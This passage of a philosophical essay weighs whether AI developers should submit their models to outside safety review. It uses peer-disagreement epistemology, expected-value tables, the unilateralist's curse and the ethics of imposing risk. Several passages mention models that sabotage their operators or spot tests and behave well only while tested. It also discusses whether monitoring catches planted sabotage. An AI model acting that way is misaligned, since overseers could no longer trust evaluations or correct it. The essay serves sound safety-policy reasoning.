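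Weatherson's argument is about Martha's motives. She doesn't value the cow's interests above her dinner, and if eating meat is permissible, she doesn't have to. Her only reason to order tofu would be a desire to avoid wrongdoing, whatever wrongdoing turns out to be. Following the philosopher Michael Smith, Weatherson calls this moral fetishism. A good person rescues a drowning child because the child is valuable, not because rescuing children is the right thing to do.

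Matheson replies that Weatherson has assumed what he needs to prove. If taking a large and unnecessary moral risk is itself wrong, someone who avoids it is responding to what makes the act wrong. He also gives the example of Trina, whose airline refunds her fare after a terrible journey and whose employer will also reimburse the fare if she submits the receipt. She and a friend agree about all the relevant facts but disagree about whether she may claim the money. Matheson thinks that if she should suspend judgment about this, she shouldn't submit the receipt.

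Trina's case is unlikely to persuade Weatherson, who could answer that she does nothing wrong if claiming the money is in fact permissible. Sepielli (2016) gives a better reply in *Moral Uncertainty and Fetishistic Motivation*, arguing that Martha could refuse the steak for the cow's sake. She thinks the cow's interests might matter, and people can care about something without being certain that it is important. Field (2019) argues in *Recklessness and Uncertainty* that moral and factual uncertainty seem to differ only because the usual examples differ in stakes, degree of doubt and evidence.

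Most of the dispute about AI safety is closer to Carla's case than to Martha's. Whether a model will sabotage its operators is a question of fact, and Weatherson condemns people who risk others' lives when they are unsure of the facts. In one of his examples, the dean of a medical school is choosing between two research plans. All ten members of his ethics committee think one plan is permissible, but four of them think the other, which involves slightly less paperwork, would be a moral catastrophe. Weatherson thinks the dean should heed the four if they know something about the plan's effects that he doesn't, but not if they only hold a different moral theory.

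On this view, a developer should take seriously a critic who has found a flaw in its tests, but could ignore one who accepts its estimate of 0.12 percent and holds a moral theory on which even that is too much risk to impose on everyone else. Van de Poel (2025) observes in *Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty* that research on when people may impose risks on others has neglected uncertainty about which moral theory is right.

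### What a review is worth

Sepielli agrees with Matheson that moral risk matters, but he doesn't think the chance that an act is wrong is enough to decide what to do. You also need to know how wrong it might be and what the reasons for doing it are. The usual way to combine these is to calculate expected value, by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does this for Jill, giving a complete cure a value of 100, partial relief 90 and death −100. Drug A then has an expected value of 90, and drugs B and C each have 0.

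Suppose a developer gains 10 from releasing a system. If the system is dangerous, the release also causes harm of 1,000. A review costs 1, catches 80 percent of dangerous systems and never rejects a safe one. The developer can release the system now, never release it, or send it for review and release it if it passes.

Suppose the developer thinks there is a 2 percent chance that the system is dangerous. Releasing it now is worth 10 minus an expected harm of 20, or −10. Holding it back is worth 0. With a review, the system has a 98.4 percent chance of passing, for an expected benefit of 9.84. There is a 0.4 percent chance that the system is dangerous and passes anyway, for an expected harm of 4. Subtracting that harm and 1 for the review itself leaves 4.84, so review is the best of the three options.

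If the developer's credence is only 0.1 percent, releasing now is worth 9 and review is worth 8.79, so the developer does slightly better without a review.

| Credence that the system is dangerous | Release now | Hold back | Review first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.00 | 0 | 8.79 |
| 0.12% | 8.80 | 0 | 8.75 |
| 1.7% | −7.00 | 0 | 5.46 |
| 2% | −10.00 | 0 | 4.84 |
| 10% | −90.00 | 0 | −11.80 |

Review becomes better than immediate release at a credence of about 1 in 800, or 0.125 percent. A developer at 0.12 percent is just below that point. If it conciliates by the geometric rule, it moves to 1.7 percent and has a strong reason to accept review. If it instead gives the conciliatory view a one-in-ten chance of being right, it moves to 0.28 percent, which is still enough. A developer's reason to accept review can therefore depend on whether it should conciliate.

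A developer that takes the plain average of the experts' estimates puts the chance that its system is dangerous at about 10 percent, and should hold the system back. Review doesn't help, because a system that passes still has about a 2 percent chance of being dangerous, and release is worthwhile only below 1 percent. Reviewers would have to catch about 92 percent of dangerous systems to make review the best option.

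These results depend heavily on the size of the harm. If it is 10,000 instead of 1,000, review beats immediate release once credence reaches about 1 in 8,000. The developer at 0.1 percent then gets an average of 0 from immediate release and 6.99 from review, so it should accept review even if it hasn't moved towards its critics at all. A developer at 2 percent should hold the system back. The larger figure seems more realistic, since a disaster that killed a large part of humanity would surely be more than 100 times as bad as an ordinary product launch is good. But as the encyclopedia points out, expected value may give implausible weight to tiny probabilities of enormous harm. If the harm is large enough, almost any credence above zero would justify a review.

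Worry about rivals changes the numbers less than one might expect. Suppose that holding back is worth −15 because a careless competitor would take over. At a credence of 2 percent, releasing now is better than holding back, as developers in a race often say. But review is still worth 4.60, much more than either. Releasing now would become better than review only if a race made the loss from review about sixteen times as large.

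### Why not make the correction in private?

A developer could accept all of this and still see no need for outside review. It could read its critics, raise its estimate to 2 percent, and have its own staff test the system again. The conciliatory view allows this, since people can change their credences on their own.

Raising the risk estimate isn't enough by itself, because a higher estimate doesn't help the developer tell dangerous systems from safe ones. If the estimate is 2 percent, a developer with no further check should hold back. The developer also has to decide how far to raise the estimate, and the people deciding are the ones whose judgment is in doubt. Similarly, a pilot who may be short of oxygen can't solve the problem by taking 10 percent off her fuel calculation, because the lack of oxygen may also affect her choice of 10 percent.

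More testing by the same staff provides new evidence, which is sometimes enough. Vlad can open the car door and let anyone see whether a child is inside, so he doesn't need an outside inspector. Matheson's friends at the restaurant can settle their argument with a calculator. AI developers have no comparably decisive check. Another thousand clean trials won't resolve critics' doubts about whether clean trials show safety, and the staff who trusted the first results will probably trust the new ones too.

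Suppose that for this reason an internal check catches only 20 percent of dangerous systems. At a credence of 2 percent, checking and then releasing whatever passes is worth −7.04, which is worse than holding back. The check would have to catch about 56 percent to be worthwhile. This calculation doesn't show that outsiders can do that well, and they may share the staff's mistakes.

The argument therefore requires a check that doesn't depend on the disputed reasoning, though the checkers don't strictly have to work outside the company. A company could set up an internal team with different assumptions, its own budget and no stake in the release. But the same executives would have to judge whether that team was independent enough, and people outside the company, who may be owed a justification for the risk they bear, would have to trust that judgment.

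## The steadfast case: a well-informed developer may trust its own judgment

The case for review so far depends on the assumption that a developer has reason to be less sure of itself when competent critics disagree with it. Defenders of the steadfast view have several arguments against this. The one that helps developers most is that a developer knows things its critics don't.

### Evidence that critics have not seen

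The philosopher Peter van Inwagen believes that free will is impossible if past events fix everything that happens later. David Lewis, whose ability he greatly admired, knew all his arguments and disagreed. Van Inwagen's best guess was that he had some insight Lewis lacked but couldn't put it into words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that if you have evidence your peer lacks, her disagreement doesn't show that you have misjudged that evidence, and you may reasonably think she would agree with you if she had it too.

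A developer's staff have used models that nobody outside has seen, and they know which problems appeared in the last model and how the team fixed them. Most critics have only published reports. Kelly (2006), in *The epistemic significance of disagreement*, counts people as peers only if they have had equal exposure to the evidence and are equally intelligent, honest and thorough. By that definition, hardly any outside critic is a developer's peer, so step 2 of the argument for review fails.

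If a peer is someone about as likely to be right, missing evidence is only one of several disadvantages a person can have. The encyclopedia also lists bias, distraction and too little time spent on the question. A critic who has never seen the test logs may be as reliable as someone who has, if the critic has studied deceptive AI systems for ten years and has no product to launch.

It also matters whether the missing evidence would change the critic's mind. Suppose a developer and a critic both start with a credence of 20 percent that a new model would sabotage its users' work. The developer then runs 2,000 trials and sees no sabotage. If a dangerous model had only a 1 percent chance of getting through those trials undetected, the result lowers that credence to about 0.25 percent, and a critic who hasn't heard about it has far too high an estimate. But if the critic thinks there is a 90 percent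 chance that a dangerous model would recognize the tests and behave well throughout, the same result lowers her credence only to 18.4 percent. She could have reached nearly the same figure by guessing that the trials were clean. So before a developer says that its critics would agree if they saw its results, it should find out what results they already assume it has.

Defenders of conciliation reply that critics have private evidence too. In Feldman's example of the dean on the quad, both onlookers have private evidence, and he still thought they should lose confidence. You need a special reason to think your private evidence is better than your peer's, and the fact that it is yours isn't one. The philosopher Michael Huemer disagrees, arguing that an experience is stronger evidence for the person who has it, but that would entitle the critic to favor her own experiences as well.

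A developer can object that the quad is a poor comparison. The two onlookers see equally well, whereas the developer can read everything its critics publish and they can't read its logs. The developer is more like an onlooker with binoculars. This is a real advantage, and she may surely go on believing that the dean is there. But she can also pass the binoculars to her friend, and if he asks for them and she refuses, he has little reason to accept her word.

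Unlike van Inwagen's insight, most of a developer's private evidence can be shared. The developer could show outsiders its test logs, its incident reports and the model itself, as it already does with people inside the company. A chief executive who approves a release has probably read a summary of the trials rather than run them herself, and an outsider could read the same summary.

A developer that says its critics would agree if they saw its evidence is making a prediction, which it can test by showing the evidence to some of them. If it refuses, it may still be right, but it is relying on an untested guess about how other people would judge its results. Having private evidence can therefore justify a developer in keeping its estimate of the risk for now, but it is a poor reason to withhold that evidence from critics.

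A developer has better reasons for keeping some of its evidence private. A full account of how testers got around a model's safeguards would teach others to do the same, and details of the security around its weights would help thieves. The public shouldn't see this evidence, but a few reviewers who had agreed to keep it confidential could. The same goes for training methods that a rival might copy, although a leak of those would mainly hurt the company.

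Tacit skill is harder to share. An engineer who has read 10,000 transcripts of a model at work may sense that something is wrong with one before she can say what. She can't give this ability to a reviewer, but she can demonstrate it. Suppose someone plants sabotage in 20 of 200 transcripts, and she finds 18 while the reviewer finds 9. He then has good reason to defer to her about transcripts from that model, but less reason to do so about the next model, which may misbehave in ways neither of them has seen.

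People also have private information about themselves. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey imagines a colleague who denies that 2 + 2 = 4. She thinks she would be justified in keeping her belief and concluding that something is wrong with him, partly because she can be surer of her own alertness and sincerity than of his. Similarly, a developer may know that it repeated the tests that gave surprising results and didn't hide unfavorable ones. Even many conciliationists would let the developer use this information, because the information doesn't depend on the disputed reasoning.

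However, a company knows less about itself than a person knows about herself. An executive can't tell by introspection whether a tired team skipped a check in the last week before a launch, so she has to ask, as an outsider would. Lackey's answer also depends on how well justified the person's belief was to begin with, and no developer can be as sure that a new model is safe as a person can be that 2 + 2 = 4.

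### Whether the developer has read the evidence correctly

Another steadfast argument doesn't require private evidence. Suppose that the developer and its critic have read the same test results and are equally good at interpreting them, but only the developer finds them reassuring. On the "right reasons" view, which Kelly defended in the 2006 paper, the developer's evidence now consists of the test results and the two opinions. The opinions carry equal weight and cancel out, leaving the test results, which support whatever they supported before. If the developer interpreted them correctly, it should keep its credence.

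Kelly argued that a person's opinion only stands in for the evidence behind it and adds no further evidence about the question. If you have read ten studies of a chemical and also count the opinion of a toxicologist who relied on the same ten, you have counted the studies twice.

Opponents of this argument point out that jurors learn something when a forensic expert tells them that the evidence supports guilt, even if they have already seen that evidence. They also question how Kelly counts the evidence. Before the critic spoke, the developer had the test results and the favorable opinion of its own competent team. If the critic's opinion cancels the team's, only the test results remain, so the developer has less support than before and should lose some confidence.

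Kelly later gave up the argument, although he has never accepted equal weight. In *Peer disagreement and higher‐order evidence*, Kelly (2010) defends the total evidence view, on which you should take account of both the original evidence and other people's opinions of it. In his example, the evidence supports a credence of 0.3 in some hypothesis, but two people misjudge it, one arriving at 0.7 and the other at 0.9. They compare their credences and settle on 0.8. On the equal weight view, 0.8 seems to be the reasonable credence for both of them. Kelly finds this absurd, since they have only averaged two mistakes.

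A developer might welcome this view because it gives the test results some weight of their own, but the view can also count against the developer. Suppose the results, properly understood, support a risk of 10 percent. The developer puts the risk at 1 percent, and a friendly evaluator puts it at 3 percent. If they average the two, they get 2 percent and both feel reassured. On Kelly's view, their agreement doesn't make 2 percent reasonable. He also accepts that the opinions of enough people can outweigh the original evidence, so a developer that faces many independent critics may have to revise its estimate substantially.

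Defenders of equal weight reply with the case of a logician who makes a subtle mistake in a proof. She is usually good at proofs, and a capable colleague has checked this one and found nothing wrong. It seems reasonable for her to believe that the proof works, because she has good evidence for it, even though the evidence is misleading. Christensen adds that the two people in Kelly's example may have responded properly to each other's opinions, and that their final credence is faulty only because of their earlier mistakes.

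The philosopher Michael Titelbaum still defends the right reasons view. He argues that being wrong about what is rational is always a failure of rationality, so misleading evidence about your own reasoning can never make a correct judgment irrational.

Even if Titelbaum is right, a developer that has misread its tests will feel just as entitled to its conclusion as one that has read them correctly. This is compatible with the theory, which is about who is justified, not how to find out. But anyone deciding whether to rely on a developer's safety judgment needs a way to tell whether that developer has read its tests correctly.

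Kelly admitted he found it "somewhat unsettling" that many people rejected his view of disagreement, but he thought he would not feel this way if he were more rational. A developer's leaders could say the same about their own unease, although it might prompt them to check something they had overlooked.

### Self-trust

You have to use your own judgment to weigh a critic's opinion against your own. The philosopher Richard Foley concludes that people may go on using the methods they trust even when others are challenging those methods. "I am entitled to make what I can of the conflict," Foley writes. Ralph Wedgwood argues that it is rational to have a basic trust in your own faculties that you don't extend to anyone else's, and David Enoch has also appealed to self-trust. Two peers who disagree may look exactly alike to an observer, but each of them has to reason from their own point of view.

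A conciliationist can agree with all of this and reply that the developer also judges the critic to be capable and well informed. If the developer trusts its own judgment, it should trust that assessment too. Self-trust would also excuse too much, because a first-year mathematics student who disagreed with two professors could appeal to it, and almost everyone thinks the student should give way.

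Alvin Plantinga makes a related argument that any response to disagreement might be mistaken, so you can do no better than believe what still seems true to you after you have thought about it. The encyclopedia's counterexample is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make two lines of equal length look unequal. The lines still look unequal after you have measured them, but you shouldn't keep believing that they are. Likewise, a model may still seem safe to its developers after they have learned of good reasons to doubt that impression.

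Self-trust is an even weaker argument for a company than for a person, because a chief executive who accepts her safety team's conclusion is already trusting other people. If outside critics disagree with the team, she has to choose which group to trust. She may have good reasons to think her employees are reliable, such as their past record, but she would need the same kind of reason to favor an outsider.

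### When the evidence allows more than one answer

Permissivists think one body of evidence can justify several different opinions. They therefore reject an assumption conciliationists often make, that when two people draw different conclusions from the same evidence, at least one of them has reasoned badly. On the permissivist view, a developer and its critic might both be reasonable, and neither would have to suspect a mistake.

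*The puzzle of scientific disagreement* (Cocchiaro and Trpin, 2025) gives an example from physics. In 1975 a group led by P. B. Price announced that it had found a magnetic monopole, a particle with a single magnetic pole. Luis Alvarez and colleagues at Berkeley rejected the claim. Sociologists who later studied the dispute argued that the data fitted both sides' theories equally well. Evidence about AI catastrophes could easily fit opposing views equally well too, because there are no past catastrophes to count, and estimates depend on how much weight people give to theoretical arguments and to the history of other technologies.

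But few permissivists think evidence allows every opinion, and the view is more plausible if the allowed range is limited. That range may not be wide enough to include estimates of both 0.12 percent and 20 percent, which differ by a factor of about 167. Cocchiaro and Trpin also argue that permissivism doesn't remove the pressure to conciliate. Even if both sides have reasoned well, one of them must be further from the truth, and neither knows which, so someone who wants to be accurate, and not merely reasonable, still has reason to move toward the other side's estimate.

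A developer that appeals to permissivism, and so says that the evidence allows both 0.12 percent and 20 percent, also can no longer say that its critics have made a mistake. The people who would bear the risk could then ask why the company should use its own figure to decide what happens to them when a much higher one is just as reasonable.

### Disputes without neutral ground

Elga defends the equal weight view but describes a limit to it that helps the steadfast side. In his example, Ann and Beth disagree about whether abortion is permissible. They also disagree about whether people have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from some terminally ill infants, and how important rights are in ethics. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about nearly all of these questions, so she doesn't regard Beth as equally likely to be right about abortion. She can't judge Beth's reliability by setting aside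 every disputed question, because hardly anything relevant would be left.

Elga counts someone as your peer only if, before learning what they thought, you would have said that the two of you were equally likely to be mistaken if you disagreed. An example in the encyclopedia shows how demanding this is. You might think that Taylor is as likely as you are to judge correctly whether the climate is warming, but also be 95 percent sure that if she denied it, she would be the one who was wrong. By Elga's definition, Taylor isn't your peer on that question.

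The dispute over AI safety may be like Ann and Beth's. A developer and a critic who disagree about the chance of catastrophe often also disagree about whether training gives models goals of their own, whether good behavior in tests will continue elsewhere, and whether people would notice a problem in time to fix it. If the developer thinks the critic is wrong on all of these questions, it doesn't regard the critic as a peer, and the equal weight view doesn't require it to move its estimate halfway toward the critic's.

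However, if there is no neutral ground for judging whether the critic is a peer or an inferior, the developer still lacks an independent reason to favor its own view. The AI dispute also has more neutral ground than the abortion dispute, because people on both sides make predictions that can be checked within months, such as when models will reach a given score on a test or whether hackers will get past a new safeguard. Those predictions bear only indirectly on catastrophe, but their accuracy is some evidence of who understands the technology.

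Elga's point also helps a developer least against the critics who are most like it. Coxon and Zarkesh chose to work at Anthropic and presumably shared much of its outlook. When such people reject a company's safety judgment, the company can't easily attribute the disagreement to a different worldview.

### Holding firm in science

Scientists often stick to unpopular theories, and many philosophers of science think this is good for science. If scientists always compromised when they disagreed, they might all end up pursuing the same idea, and nobody would be left to discover the mistake if it was wrong. Cocchiaro and Trpin discuss a dispute from the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic between Johan Giesecke, an adviser to Sweden's public health agency, and Neil Ferguson, who led Imperial College's response team. The two had much the same data but disagreed about how deadly the virus was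 and whether strict measures would save many lives in the long run.

In *The Mix Matters*, Justin, Šešelja and colleagues tested this with a computer simulation. Groups of 3 to 12 simulated scientists chose between two slot machines, which represented rival hypotheses. One paid out 50.1 percent of the time and the other 50.0 percent. In each of 10,000 rounds, every scientist played one machine 1,000 times and shared the results. In some groups the scientists then averaged their opinions, and in others they used only the data.

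When the scientists always played the machine they thought was better, the groups that averaged settled on the right one significantly less often than the groups that held firm. Averaging gave all members of a group the same favorite, so misleading early results could send everyone to the worse machine, and then nobody would collect data on the better one. This disadvantage disappeared when each scientist had a 1 in 200 chance per round of trying the other machine, and it nearly disappeared when scientists waited 50 rounds before switching. With that wait, groups of ten that averaged reached the right answer 93.1 percent of the time, compared with 95.7 percent for those that held firm.

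The group benefits when its members go on testing different hypotheses, which they can do without being confident in them. The rules for what to investigate are different from the rules for what to believe. As Justin and colleagues point out, a scientist can suspend judgment about a hypothesis because a peer rejects it and still gather evidence on it.

A developer's safety team may therefore be right to keep working on a monitoring method that most outsiders consider hopeless. But that doesn't entitle the team to believe the method works, or the company to release a model whose safety depends on it. In the simulation, a scientist who backs the wrong machine harms nobody. Cocchiaro and Trpin are sympathetic to steadfast scientists, but they say that scientists whose findings affect public safety also have to consider what happens if they are wrong. They cite research concluding that stricter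 measures in Sweden would have significantly reduced the human toll of the pandemic.

An earlier simulation by the philosopher Igor Douven gave a different result. Steadfast groups got fairly close to the truth quickly, while conciliatory groups took longer but ended up closer. Justin and colleagues doubt that Douven's model represents conciliation properly. If the trade-off is real, though, a developer deciding whether a model is safe should usually prefer the slower, more accurate method.

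### Zuckerberg and Huang

In September 2026 the heads of two technology companies publicly defended something like the steadfast view, although their reasons were commercial and legal. Amodei had just proposed that companies and countries coordinate a slowdown in AI development, and OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk had supported the idea. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg replied that each lab already has "the responsibility and incentive" to go no faster than it safely can, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). He told NBC News that a lab that sees problems should take the time it needs internally, and added, "I don't think that we need some kind of industrywide coordination," according to The Express Tribune's *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026).

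Zuckerberg gave two reasons to trust the labs. The first is that "people won't want to use agents that are misaligned with them," as he wrote in a post quoted in *Mark Zuckerberg says market forces can keep AI safe* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The second is that labs face "significant liability" if their models cause harm. He cited Meta as an example, saying it had held back its Muse agent for several months to make it safer, without first asking its rivals to do the same.

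Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, went further, saying, "The market forces are already there — we don't need any new laws" (Huamani, 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*). Huang thinks a company should pause if it notices that a product isn't safe, but that otherwise companies should "run as fast as they can." He called the choice between speed and safety a "false choice." Nvidia sells chips to AI developers, so it would lose money if they slowed down.

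Both men are in effect offering higher-order evidence. If a company would be badly hurt by a mistake, it has a reason to judge carefully, and other people have a reason to trust its judgment. This argument is partly right. An agent that deletes its users' files will soon lose those users, and the Muse delay, if Zuckerberg describes it accurately, is a case of a company slowing down without being ordered to.

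But customers mainly notice whether an agent does what they ask. They have much less reason to care if it also does what a hacker asks, and a model that only the company's own staff use has no customers. Liability covers more kinds of harm, but it comes late. The Express Tribune notes that in August Meta agreed to pay about $18 billion to settle claims that it had misled consumers about the harm its platforms could do to children and teenagers. That is a large sum even for Meta, but the company agreed to it only after the conduct the states complained of. An AI catastrophe could do more damage than any company could pay for. Most importantly, both men rely on the company to notice that something is wrong, and the critics doubt that it will.

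In *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg also criticizes people who think that only "an extreme concentration of power" can protect the world from AI, and he proposes a balance of power as the foundation of safety. This is a reasonable worry about a single body that could block any company's model, but it gives less support to a company that wants to judge its own models without an outside check.

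Mark Zuckerberg rejects coordination between AI companies but accepts outside review, at least when a lab arranges it for itself. The Spanish newspaper Diario de Navarra's *Mark Zuckerberg apuesta por evaluadores independientes para analizar las IA* (2026) led with his support for independent evaluators in place of a slowdown. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *扎克伯格加入AI安全论战* (2026) reports that, in the same post in which he rejected Amodei's slowdown, he called it best practice to bring in independent evaluators and advisers. He said Meta's superintelligence lab already did so in several areas, other labs could do the same, and a larger and more diverse group of evaluators would help. He gave no sign of having lost confidence in Meta's judgment, and said only that the evaluators had helped it get better results.

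## The case for review however confident the developer is

A developer can accept outside review without doubting itself, much as an honest treasurer can welcome an auditor. Two arguments for review don't require the developer to change its credence, so they don't need step 3 of the original argument. One is about what happens when several developers each decide for themselves, and the other is about what a developer owes to the people it puts at risk.

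### How the most optimistic developer decides for everyone

In 1859 a grazier named Thomas Austin brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia, saying that a few could do little harm and would provide some hunting. They multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Many other people could have imported rabbits, but their restraint made no difference once Austin went ahead. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses the case to illustrate a general problem. When several parties can each take an action that affects everyone, and each relies on its own estimate of whether the action would do good, the most optimistic party decides for all of them, and a single overestimate is enough for the action to happen.

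Suppose five developers could each release a new kind of system that is too dangerous to release, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of misjudging it as safe. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9^5, or about 59 percent, so there is about a 41 percent chance that at least one releases it. With ten developers, that chance rises to about 65 percent. For N developers who each have a chance p of making the mistake, it is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

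The developers in this example, like the actors in the model that Bostrom and colleagues use, all want what is best for the world and are as likely to underestimate an action's value as to overestimate it, but only the overestimates lead to action. Commercial pressure would increase the risk. If it raised each developer's chance of error to 20 percent, the chance that at least one goes ahead would be 67 percent.

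Economists call a similar problem the winner's curse. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, explains that the winner of an auction may have paid too much, since all the other bidders thought the item was worth less.

A confident developer may say that its own chance of error is far below 10 percent. Even if it is zero, there is a 34 percent chance that at least one of the other four will make the mistake. The developer therefore has a reason to want outside review for all five, and it could hardly propose a rule that exempted only itself. This argument supports a shared rule, because a developer that accepts review alone can reduce the total risk only from 41 percent to 34 percent.

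### When developers make the same mistakes

Real developers probably don't make mistakes independently. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and safety teams at different companies read much of the same research. If all five developers always made the same judgment, the chance of at least one releasing the dangerous system would be 10 percent, the same as for a single developer. If they shared a judgment half the time and judged independently the other half, the chance would be about 25 percent.

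Correlated mistakes therefore weaken the curse, but they also make a majority vote, the obvious remedy, less effective. Suppose the five developers agree to release the system only if a majority think it is safe. If their mistakes are independent, a dangerous system is released 0.9 percent of the time. This rises to 5.4 percent if they share a judgment half the time, and to 10 percent if they always agree, in which case the vote achieves nothing. Developers that make the same mistakes therefore need a check from someone who doesn't share them.

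The model also assumes that everyone is judging the same action. That fits some decisions well, such as whether to let AI systems do most of the work of building their successors, or whether to publish the weights of models above a certain level of capability. It fits less well when each developer is judging its own AI model. With five developers, the chance that at least one makes a mistake is still higher than with one, but one company's caution about its model is little evidence of whether another's is safe.

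### Complying without agreeing

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity for people who are acting for the common good and can each go ahead, or block the others, alone. Under this principle, each person should become less likely to act alone, until the group as a whole could expect to act neither too often nor too rarely.

The paper describes three ways to do this. One is for the parties to share their evidence and reasoning, but people often still disagree afterward, and the information is sometimes dangerous to share.

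Developers can also adjust their own estimates, as a sensible bidder offers less than she first thinks an item is worth. Each developer would ask what it should believe if it were the only one that wanted to go ahead, because only then would its decision make a difference. Suppose it began with a credence of 1 percent that the system was dangerous, and each of the five developers has a 10 percent chance of error in either direction. If it is the only one to judge the system safe, its verdict cancels one of the four warnings. Each of the other three multiplies the odds of danger by nine, and together they raise its credence to 88 percent. This is a large concession to the other developers' judgments, and a developer that stands by its own view despite disagreement would reject it.

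The third way is for each party to keep its own estimate but let the group decide what happens. Bostrom and colleagues sum this up as "comply in action, defy in thought." Even a silly rule, such as letting only the tallest person decide, would lift the curse, because the outcome would no longer depend on whoever was most optimistic. More sensible rules are to defer to existing laws and institutions, or to hold a majority vote. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety together. They kept to the agreement until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, which produced guidelines for resuming the work.

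An outside reviewer can reduce the risk without being a better judge than the developers, as the example of the tallest person shows. Suppose a single outside body must approve the new kind of system and, like each developer, has a 10 percent chance of misjudging a dangerous one as safe. If its mistakes are independent of the developers', the chance of a dangerous release falls from 41 percent to about 4 percent.

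It is less clear who should belong to the group that decides. A vote among those able to act is easy to organize, but Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people lack the ability only because they decided long ago that it would be wrong to acquire it. This is a serious problem for frontier AI, because people who think the technology is too dangerous to build seldom start companies to build it. A vote among developers would therefore leave out many of the people most likely to vote no. Bostrom and colleagues also consider giving a vote to everyone the action would affect, but don't settle who should vote.

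### Good acts that the principle would block

The usual objection to the principle is that much of human progress came from people who ignored the majority. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most of his colleagues with access to them presumably thought leaking them would do no good, so a vote among them would have kept the papers secret. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that a 2013 draft of the paper proposing the principle admitted that it might have required Galileo to obey the Church, an example left out of the published version.

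Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember mavericks' successes better than their failures, and that a vote including outsiders might have favored Ellsberg. They add that past scholars were probably too deferential, so the curse may have done some good by countering that deference. Scientists today win prizes for originality, so this correction is less necessary. This last point is plausible but hard to test.

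Different rules also block different numbers of good acts. The table shows this for the same five developers, whose mistakes are independent, if each also has a 10 percent chance of misjudging a safe system as dangerous.

| Who must think the system is safe | Dangerous system released | Safe system held back |
|---|---|---|
| Any one developer | 41% | 0.001% |
| A majority | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five | 0.001% | 41% |

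A majority vote avoids nearly all the dangerous releases and blocks few safe ones. Requiring everyone's agreement reverses the curse, because the most pessimistic party then decides for all. Bostrom and colleagues mention the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto most resolutions. Anyone designing an outside review should therefore be wary of giving vetoes to many reviewers.

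Ellsberg's situation was also unlike a developer's. He couldn't have asked for a review without revealing his plan, whereas a company can submit a model for review and still release it a few weeks later. He was also showing outsiders evidence that an institution had kept from them, which is close to the purpose of outside review. The objection would be much stronger if a developer applied the principle to its own staff, because an employee who wanted to publish alarming test results might well be outvoted by her colleagues. The principle is therefore safer when applied to building and releasing systems than to warning people about them.

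### What a developer owes to the people at risk

The curse is a reason for review because developers make mistakes, whereas accountability would be a reason to review even a developer that never made one.

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a family in a taxi approaching a bridge that has begun to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. The family would say no, but the driver did ask them. Häggström contrasts him with Sam Altman, who was then about to decide whether to release GPT-5. Häggström thought the release might endanger the lives of eight billion people, and Altman had asked few or none of them. If the driver had instead been sure he could make the jump, hadn't asked, and had landed safely, his passengers would still have a complaint, because he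 would have staked their lives on his own opinion.

Philosophers have found it hard to say exactly what the complaint is. Hansson (2003), in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance*, starts from the idea that everyone has a moral right not to be exposed to risk, though other considerations can override it. But almost everything people do exposes someone to some risk, so a strict right would forbid even driving to work. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* examines two ways to avoid this, either counting only risks above some threshold or allowing risks but requiring compensation. It finds serious practical problems with both, and concludes that the right probably isn't tenable unless someone can defend a particular threshold. Compensation would be impossible after a catastrophe that left nobody to pay or receive it.

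There is no agreed threshold for acceptable risk from AI. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson would not halt AI development if its chance of causing human extinction were below 2 percent. Häggström discusses this figure and warns against applying one like it to each new model separately. If every release carried an independent 2 percent risk, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases. Several developers could each stay within their own limits while the total risk became intolerable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists acceptable risk as an unsolved problem and says that affected members of the public should help to work on it. At present, a developer that calls its risk acceptable has usually set the standard and measured the risk itself.

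Requiring everyone's consent isn't practical, because any one person could then stop any large project. Häggström concludes that developers need collective consent through democratic elections in which AI risk is a central issue. Outside review is a much smaller demand, because developers would have to justify the risk but wouldn't need everyone to accept it.

*Dominating Risk Impositions* (Maheshwari and Nyholm, 2022) better explains why review would help. In 2018 residents of Chandler, Arizona, slashed the tires of self-driving cars that Google was testing on their streets. One couple, whose ten-year-old son had nearly been hit, complained that nobody had asked whether they wanted to take part in the test. Maheshwari and Nyholm argue that the company wronged such people even if its cars never hurt them, because it dominated them. One party dominates another when it can interfere with their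 choices as it pleases without having to answer for it. The standard example is an enslaved man whose kind master lets him do whatever he likes but could stop doing so at any time.

On this account, a developer's confidence doesn't matter, because the residents of Chandler would have had the same complaint even if Google's engineers had been right about the risk. It also makes the problem of paralysis easier to manage. Ordinary drivers endanger one another, but under rules that bind them all, and the police can take away their licenses. A developer could likewise go on imposing some risk if it had to justify that risk to people who could examine its reasons. If the developer says only that it is confident, outsiders have nothing to examine. They can't read the test logs, but reviewers could read them on their behalf.

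Developers are already partly accountable to courts, customers and legislators. Maheshwari and Nyholm accept that domination comes in degrees, so these checks reduce it somewhat. But the checks mostly operate after the harm, and people who don't like the risk of an AI catastrophe can't move somewhere safer.

The account may also require more than many supporters of review have in mind. The philosopher Philip Pettit, whose theory Maheshwari and Nyholm use, holds that power is arbitrary when the people subject to it have no control over how it is used. Evaluators whom a developer can hire and dismiss at will wouldn't give the public that control. A panel of experts who answered to nobody would only add a second arbitrary power over the public. Reviewers would have to answer in some way to the people at risk.

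### Judges in their own cause

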